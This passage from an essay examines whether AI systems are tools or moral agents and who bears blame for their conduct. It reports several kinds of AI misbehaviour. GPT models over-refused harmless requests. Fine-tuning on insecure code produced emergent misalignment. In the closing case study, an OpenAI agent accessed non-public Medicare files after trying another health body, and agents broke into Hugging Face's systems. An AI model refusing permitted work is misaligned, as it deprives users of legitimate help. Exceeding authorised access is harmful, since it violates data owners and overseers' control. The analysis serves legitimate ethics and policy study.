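If a person with stable values would rather fund a clinic than a stadium, we can expect her to still prefer the clinic if it would treat more patients. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of statements and reported that the larger models had coherent preferences. This would be hard to reconcile with the view that AI systems are neutral tools, which are supposed to have no preferences.

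Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the claim more strictly. They took 100 of the statements and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most attractive. When the models compared these versions directly, their choices matched this order about 97 per cent of the time. The researchers then paired every version with 30 other statements, ran each comparison 20 times, and counted how often the model picked the version. A model with coherent preferences should never pick a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one. Win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90 per cent would pass this test, but the series would fail if the fifth figure were 48.

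On average, the models passed in 59.5 per cent of cases. The worst model passed in about 10 per cent and the best in about 80 per cent. The worst had not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Bigger models were not reliably more coherent, but letting a model reason before it answered helped a lot. With reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 rose from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, and the standard version from 41.3 to 58.6 per cent.

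These figures are well above chance, since seven different win rates in random order would come out in ascending order only once in 5,040 times. So the models are not neutral in the simple sense of choosing at random. But a model that fails four times in ten lacks the settled values people expect of a responsible adult. The test is too strict in one way, because one small dip fails a series that otherwise rises steadily, and too lenient in another, because a model that always picked the first statement it saw would win exactly half the time at every level and pass. Ajayi and colleagues also did not test people, who might do worse than they expect.

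Lazar suspects that models are most coherent on subjects close to those that developers trained them on, and that on other subjects they reflect the inconsistent opinions in human writing. He has not yet tested this. If he is right, a model's values come from its developer and extend only as far as its training, which fits the value-laden view better than neutrality or human-like agency.

### Changing a model's character

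In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that further training a helpful chatbot on a narrow task, writing computer code with hidden security flaws, could make it give harmful answers even to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why only some answers go bad. They describe the effect as broad but uneven, so a retrained model may still answer many questions properly. They tried different training schedules but found none that taught the narrow lesson equally well without spreading the harm. They could predict how badly the model would answer a test question after the narrow training from its internal activity when it read that question before the training. The training also shifted the model's internal activity in partly similar ways for the training examples and for the unrelated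 questions.

This result suggests that something inside the model connects writing unsafe code with giving cruel advice, and it would be natural to call this a character. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model is only a large collection of separate answers, because changing one answer would then leave the others alone, just as teaching a calculator that 2 + 2 = 5 would not make it wrong about square roots.

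But imitation may explain it too. In human writing, people who sabotage other people's computers are often villains in other ways. A model that has learned to write like a saboteur may keep imitating such a person when someone asks it about marriage or medicine. Lazar describes a popular version of this theory, in which a model learns to imitate a vast number of characters from its training text, and the developer's later training makes one of them dominant. Imitation can last, however, and if a model never stopped imitating one character, it would make little practical difference whether people called that character the model's own.

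The experiment clearly counts against the idea that the model has a *stable* character like a decent adult's. An honest programmer whose employer makes her write unsafe code may become careless or resentful, but she is unlikely to start recommending cruelty to strangers. The experiment also counts against the view that AI is harmful whatever its design. The same model was helpful before the extra training and harmful after it, so the harm depended on training that its developer could have left out.

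### Tools or characters

Developers disagree about how much character a model should have. Anthropic trains its model Claude using a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to Lazar, Anthropic relies on open-ended moral reasoning, while OpenAI's approach is more like a legal code. He compares the rules behind ChatGPT to a content moderation policy, and thinks an agent that works in many unforeseen situations needs something closer to a guide to life.

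On this reading, Anthropic treats its model more as an agent with values, and OpenAI treats its own more as a tool that follows instructions. Neither company fits this contrast perfectly, and Lazar clearly prefers Anthropic's approach. *Governing AI through character* (2026), a critical study of Anthropic's public texts, argues that the company decides in advance how far Claude's judgement may go. Claude may disagree openly and refuse harmful requests, but Anthropic counts some other kinds of disagreement as misalignment. The company also chooses the principles, the training examples and the thresholds. Human employees work within limits too, but they did not get their moral values from their employer.

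Lazar and two colleagues, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali, tested how such differences affect models' responses to realistic cases. In some, a person wants help getting round a rule that is unjust, absurd or made by people with no right to make it, and helping would harm nobody. In others, a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, helped in nearly all of them, including many where the request was obviously harmful. Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished the cases better, though they also refused too often.

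Grok behaved most like a neutral tool, since it did what users asked. The GPT models sided with whoever had made the rule, no matter who was asking or why. Critics of the idea that tools are neutral would call this a leaning, though it shows little sensitivity to reasons. Claude and Gemini came closer to what one would expect of a moral agent. Google has not published its training methods, but from the outside they seem less focused on moral reasoning than Anthropic's, so a written constitution is evidently not the only way to get this result.

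Refusing a request is at least a kind of action, whereas most of the other tests ask only what a model thinks someone should do. Lazar distinguishes recognising reasons from acting on them, and admits that his laboratory has worked mostly on recognising them. The difference matters more as companies give AI agents real work, and some agents have already gone beyond what their developers or users allowed. Misconduct does not prove that a machine is not a moral agent, since people also do things they know are wrong. People who do so usually feel torn beforehand or make excuses afterwards, which shows that they accepted the rule they broke. A model can write such excuses just as well, so researchers would have to look inside it to find out whether the rule influenced its decision.

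## Positions between the two sides, and whom each would blame

People usually have to decide who is responsible for an AI agent's misconduct long before researchers have examined the agent's internal workings. Deborah Johnson, Peter-Paul Verbeek and Philip Brey each offer a way to decide this while treating the machine as neither a neutral tool nor a moral agent like a person. All three think machines matter morally and leave responsibility with people. They disagree about what machines contribute and whether "agency" is a good word for it.

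### Johnson's moral entities

Johnson builds on her point that people design computers but not stones. A search engine turns the words someone types into a list of pages because programmers built it to do so, although they never chose any particular list. Johnson says that such a program has "intentionality", by which she means that its makers set it up to behave in certain ways and that it stays set up after they stop working on it. She does not mean that the program itself intends anything.

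Johnson thinks the designer, the system and the user all contribute when somebody acts with a computer, and she wants moral evaluation to cover all three. The designer sets up the system, the user puts it to work, and the system lets the user do things he otherwise couldn't, as an artificial limb does. An inspector at the bank could criticise the programmers for leaving rent payments out of the data, the managers for relying on a single cut-off, and the loan program for refusing people who would repay. Johnson would not blame the program, but she would call it a moral entity, because its behaviour makes a moral difference and people could have made it behave differently.

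David Gunkel, an American philosopher of technology, objects that this is a more complex form of the tool view. The machine now has a part in the action, but people designed that part, and responsibility always returns to them. Gunkel seems right about blame. Pitt and Johnson would blame the same managers for wronging the woman who wanted a van. But suppose the bank sells the program to a credit union whose members want to help small businesses. Nobody there puts profit ahead of the woman's van, yet the program still refuses her. Pitt and Johnson would both say that the credit union chose badly, but Johnson could also criticise the program itself.

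Programs that learn are a harder problem for her. She imagines one that damages other people's computers and gets better at it with practice, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She thinks this changes nothing, because "it learns as it was programmed to learn". People who build or release such a program risk consequences they cannot foresee, so they should be careful.

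Johnson's answer handles blame well but is weaker on where the program's behaviour comes from. Suppose the loan program retrains itself every night and begins to refuse people who have moved house three times in five years, because a few such borrowers defaulted. No programmer or manager thought about house moves, so Johnson can trace the new pattern only to a general decision to let the program learn. Just as a gambler who bets his rent money is responsible for losing it even though he did not intend to, the bank may be responsible for the refusals without having put that pattern into the program.

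### Verbeek on ultrasound scans

Verbeek's theory deals better with effects that nobody intended. Selinger's *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory* introduces a debate in which three philosophers comment on Verbeek's book *Moralizing Technology* (2011) and Verbeek replies. Verbeek's main example is the ultrasound scan, which gives expectant parents new decisions to make, since even refusing the scan is a choice. He says that nobody developed ultrasound to change how people decide about abortion, but it did so because it can reveal a serious disease before birth.

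Verbeek calls this mediation. Technologies affect what people perceive and what they can do, and so help shape what they intend. Designers can sometimes use this influence deliberately. The Dutch firm Eternally Yours wanted people to keep their furniture longer, so the designer Sigrid Smits stitched a pattern into a couch's velour that appears only as the fabric wears. The owner can still throw the couch away, but it becomes more interesting just when other couches begin to look shabby.

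Verbeek concludes from such cases that moral agency belongs to people and technologies together. If a man shoots somebody, the agent is the man and the gun together. This resembles Latour's view, but Verbeek still distinguishes people from things, and he says that technologies cannot bear responsibility. He also redefines freedom. He thinks people are never free of technological influence, but they are free if they can understand that influence and take a position on it, as parents do when they ask what a scan might show before agreeing to it.

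Critics complain that Verbeek leaves unclear how much of morality he gives to things. Ibo van de Poel, who also rejects neutrality, finds that Verbeek sometimes claims only the combination of person and thing has agency, and sometimes that the thing has some too. The first claim would not support the second, just as van de Poel's ability to think does not imply that his leg, which is part of him, can think.

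Martin Peterson objects that the theory covers too much. Verbeek says that binoculars and thermometers share in people's intentionality because they help create new experiences. But the Matterhorn also gives climbers experiences they could not have elsewhere, and nobody thinks mountains have moral intentions. Peterson also asks how the man who fired the gun can be fully responsible if the agent was the man and the gun together.

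Verbeek replies that he never claimed that things are moral agents. He says that neither things nor people have moral agency by themselves. He adds, convincingly, that Peterson looks for moral significance only in what people intended, and so would miss what ultrasound did to parents. Verbeek could also answer the Matterhorn example by saying that engineers can redesign a scanner but not a mountain. That is a good reason to study how scanners influence people, but not a reason to call the influence agency. His claim that people have no moral agency by themselves is also too strong, since a man who walks past a drowning child does wrong no matter what objects he has with him.

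Van de Poel thinks the debate about agency rests on the false choice that Johnson complained about. Laws, like machines, shape how people behave. Citizens judge laws to be just or unjust, and parliaments rewrite them, but nobody thinks a law must be an agent to deserve criticism.

### Brey's moral factors

Machines could be "moral factors", Brey's (2014) term in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* for anything in a network of people and things that helps to determine how someone behaves or how well things turn out. A factor can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. If the aim is safe driving, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor, and a pothole that makes drivers slow down is an accidental positive one. Oil that someone pours on the road to cause a crash is an intentional negative factor.

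He applies the idea to surveillance cameras. To find out whether the cameras in a public square protect people's privacy, an investigator would examine the software, the operators' training, the rules they follow and who can enter the room with the screens. A weakness in any of these might compromise someone's privacy, and the city might fix it more easily by locking a door than by rewriting the software.

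Brey does not call the cameras agents, because he thinks people need the word to mark a difference. A council can only move or remove a speed bump that is in the wrong place, whereas people can also reason with a driver who goes too fast. This contrast is less clear now that users argue with language models every day. Brey expected that some machines would learn to reason about right and wrong, and suggested calling them "quasi-moral agents". He doubted that they could be responsible, because they would lack free will and could not feel pleasure or pain.

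Brey's term "moral factor" is weak because it covers almost everything. When a car crashes, the rain, the pothole, the driver's drinking and the navigation app may all be moral factors, and nobody can decide what to do from a list of them alone. Even Pitt could accept the list, since he doesn't deny that objects have effects, only that they contain values. Brey answers that the list helps people assign responsibility afterwards. Once investigators know what contributed to a result, they can ask which people could have arranged things better.

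This is useful because people often blame whoever was closest to the accident. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elish thinks the public and the media tend to blame a pilot or maintenance worker who had little control over the system, rather than the people higher up who made the decisions. The clerk who has to tell the woman that the bank has refused her loan is in the same position.

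### Is there a responsibility gap?

Johnson, Verbeek and Brey all assume that investigators will find someone responsible if they look hard enough. Andreas Matthias denied this in 2004, arguing that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose the wrong target, and they could not have predicted this choice. The commander who launched it did not choose these victims. The weapon cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. If all of this is true, it seems that nobody can fairly be blamed.

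A responsibility gap differs from what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a harm. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces the accidents to software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of the first reports. Investigators found it hard to blame any single person, because each failure might have been harmless without the others. But many of the people involved could have acted differently, so they still shared the blame.

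A real gap in responsibility exists only if nobody did anything wrong earlier. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink. They want organisations to arrange their use of machines so that a bad result can always be traced to at least one person who understood the system well enough to answer for it. By this standard, a company that knew its product was unpredictable when it released it cannot use that as an excuse.

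Some harms would still be nobody's fault. Suppose a hospital tests a program for two years, finds it detects tumours better than any of its doctors, and keeps checking its results. One day the program misses a tumour for a reason no one could have guessed. Blaming the hospital would be unfair, just as it would be unfair to blame a careful surgeon who loses a patient through misfortune. Matthias could reply that machines will make such misfortunes much more common. If so, the hospital could compensate the patient even though it did nothing wrong, as many countries already require of firms whose products injure people.

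What people can foresee also changes, so a responsibility gap may exist for the first accident of its kind but not for the second. In 1990 Batya Friedman discussed a programmer who released a self-copying program on the internet and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he expected. She asked whether he had been negligent, given how little experience anyone had with such programs. Nobody would accept inexperience as an excuse for this today.

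Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies. The tumour patient's family, for example, might have no one to resent, but they could still ask the hospital to explain what happened and to change its procedures. This is a sensible view of what people should do after an accident. Matthias could accept it and still say that the gap he described was in blame, since an explanation does not give the family anyone to blame.

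In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm accepts that self-driving cars and military robots have a limited kind of agency, but says that they act in collaboration with people who set their goals, supervise them and can change or stop them. He holds those people responsible in roughly the way that a manager is responsible for what she tells a junior employee to do. The comparison works well if somebody is supervising. A company that runs thousands of AI agents at once cannot have a person read everything they do, but its managers can answer for the company's decision that so little supervision was enough.

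### Whether the word "agent" lets people off

Even if there is no responsibility gap, people may act as though there were one. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost because people treat a machine as a moral agent. Suppose an AI system rejects a claim for disability benefit, and an official tells the claimant the system made the decision. The claimant has nobody to argue with, although several people chose the system, set its rules and decided that the official could not overrule it.

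Schmitz and Bryson argue that a moral agent in an organisation must respond reliably to penalties. People do, because they dislike losing money, status or freedom, and nobody can simply remove that dislike. But an engineer can make a program avoid penalties one day and ignore them the next. Floridi and Sanders describe deleting a program as a way of holding it accountable. Schmitz and Bryson therefore see no point in this description, and compare deletion to swatting a fly, which nobody regards as holding a moral agent responsible. They admit that the practical difference is small, because Floridi and Sanders also want people to control artificial agents.

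They do not think current AI systems are ordinary tools either, because one system can do many jobs and may act without waiting for each instruction. They compare AI with an organisation's rules and procedures, which let its staff do more but never take over their responsibility. On this view, ethics sinks result from design choices and are avoidable. A public body should know which person answers for each decision, its staff should be able to check the system's work, and it should not use AI where this would make it less legitimate. Staff can check the work without understanding the system's internal numbers. For example, if a program marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether it is right.

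People also disagree about whether engineers should try to build moral machines. Wendell Wallach, who opposed autonomous weapons, and the philosopher Colin Allen think they should, since some machines will have to make choices that affect people's safety. Their examples, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, are a robot that has to decide which of several bombs to defuse first and a driverless car that must either hit a dog or brake and risk injuring the driver behind.

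Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins reject the usual arguments for building artificial moral agents in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They think a machine can be safe without being moral. A lawnmower, for instance, needs only a good sensor to stop when it touches a foot. They also worry that calling machines moral agents will make it easier for designers and companies to escape blame.

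Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan reply in *Making Moral Machines* (2021) that robots and AI systems are entering social settings in which they will need moral skills. They would rather ask what sort of moral machine suits which purpose than accept or reject all of them. A care robot might need to notice that a patient is embarrassed and leave the room, and a list of safety rules would probably not cover that. This seems right. The worry about blame remains, but giving a robot moral skills does not commit anyone to holding it responsible. A nursing home can train its staff to be considerate and still be liable for what they do, and it could be liable for a considerate robot in the same way. Wallach and Allen themselves warn that focusing narrowly on the robot's decisions could confuse people about who is responsible for it.

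### Experiments on blame

Psychologists have tested whether people shift blame to machines. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about fatal accidents involving cars in which a human and a machine shared control. If only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but if both did, they blamed the machine less. This is the opposite of what van Wynsberghe and Robbins feared, but it may not be good news, because the driver could easily become a moral crumple zone.

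Other studies found that people put more blame on the machine. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Gabriel Lima and colleagues described bail decisions made with advice from either a human or an AI system. People blamed the two about equally for bad advice, but were more willing to say that the human had a duty to get the decision right. Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024) found that people blamed an AI system more if they thought it had a human-like mind. This matters because companies decide how human their products seem. Schmitz and Bryson cite evidence that features such as emotional expressions strongly influence whether people give a machine moral status.

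Blaming a machine does harm mainly when it leads people to blame the company less. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023) that people were less angry when an algorithm discriminated against job applicants than when a person did, because they thought the algorithm had no prejudiced motive. They were also less inclined to hold the company legally liable, though the lack of a motive does not make a rejected applicant any better off. The result supports the concern that machines can shield companies from blame. It also suggests that people may excuse a company when the machine seems to have no mind, as well as when it seems to have one.

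In all these experiments, people read short descriptions of events that had not affected them. Someone who had lost a job or a relative might judge differently. Even a reliable finding about whom people blame would not show whom they ought to blame.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. The company later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

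OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. It did so by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office did not hear for another nine days. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes him as saying, "Our response here was not good enough."

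The theories disagree about what happened on 19 June, but none of them is needed to judge the delay, because people made the decisions behind it and the agent had no part in them. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

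| Position | What it implies about the agent | Who should answer for the opened files |
|---|---|---|
| AI is bad in itself | It did what one should expect of a technology that nobody should have built | The companies that build such systems and the governments that welcome them |
| Neutral tool | It did nothing right or wrong | The people at OpenAI who ran it |
| Agent without a mind (Floridi and Sanders) | It was the source of a bad act and so is accountable, and engineers should modify or delete it | The agent is accountable, but only people can be morally responsible |
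| Agent like a human | It did wrong if it had the necessary intentions and understanding | The agent, if it qualifies, together with the people who ran it |
| Moral entity (Johnson) | It acted with its designers and users, never alone | OpenAI, which was both designer and user |
| Mediation (Verbeek) | It and the people who used it produced the act together | OpenAI's staff, including those who shaped what the agent could do |
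| Moral factor (Brey) | It was a negative factor that nobody intended | Anyone who could have arranged things better, mainly at OpenAI |
| Responsibility gap (Matthias) | It cannot be responsible | Nobody, if no one at OpenAI could have foreseen or controlled what it did |

Most of these positions would blame OpenAI, partly because the same company built the agent, gave it its task and decided which safeguards to leave out. With the loan program, one firm might write the software, another might sell it and a bank might use it. In OpenAI's case, Johnson's three contributors were a machine and a single company, so there were fewer parties than usual to share the blame.

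In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon calls the breach accidental, saying that people can use AI agents "in an accidental way", with results they did not intend. It may have been an accident on the part of the people at OpenAI, but it is less clear that it was one on the agent's part. The agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body before it turned to Medicare. By List's test, this persistence is some evidence that the agent was pursuing a goal, but it does not show that the agent understood that the files were private or cared whether they were. Without such evidence, treating the agent as a human-like wrongdoer would be premature.

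Brey's approach might also lead investigators to look at Services Australia. Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should do more to protect their websites, and he agreed that the breach might have gone undetected if OpenAI had not reported it. Weak protection was probably a moral factor in Brey's sense, and the agency has a duty to improve it. But just as an open window does not excuse a burglar, weak protection does not transfer OpenAI's responsibility to the portal's owner.

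A defender of the responsibility gap could fairly argue that OpenAI may not have foreseen the breach, since KBC reports that security experts called it the first of its kind. But the company knew that it was running an agent without the usual safeguards, and it could have watched the agent more closely. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests and that an alarm goes off if they misuse the internet. Unless such monitoring was impossible in June, the breach was at least partly within the company's control.

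Foreseeability is also an issue in a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed in November over a later incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. The complaint calls that attack "entirely foreseeable" (Grande, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, 2026). OpenAI told reporters that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This may show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but a problem is also easier to foresee when the whole industry knows about it. The state is suing the company and asking the court to change how it does business, and nobody has proposed putting the agents on trial.

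Australia may settle the question of blame in advance. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The federal police later said they had not begun an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), they include considering a duty to report AI safety incidents within a set time, and options for a "failure to prevent" offence.

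Under a law of this kind, a company could be held responsible for not stopping its agent, and a court would not have to decide whether the agent had intentions. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they did not know "the computer was loaded". Burke compares the agent to a gun, but people who think the agent itself did wrong could support the same law, just as people who blame an employee can also want his employer held liable.

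The offence is still a proposal, and it would have to excuse a company that took every reasonable precaution. The reporting duty would address the part of the Medicare case that was most clearly a human failure. Companies that report promptly may also receive some protection from penalties, which would give them a reason to tell the people affected before fully understanding what their agent did.
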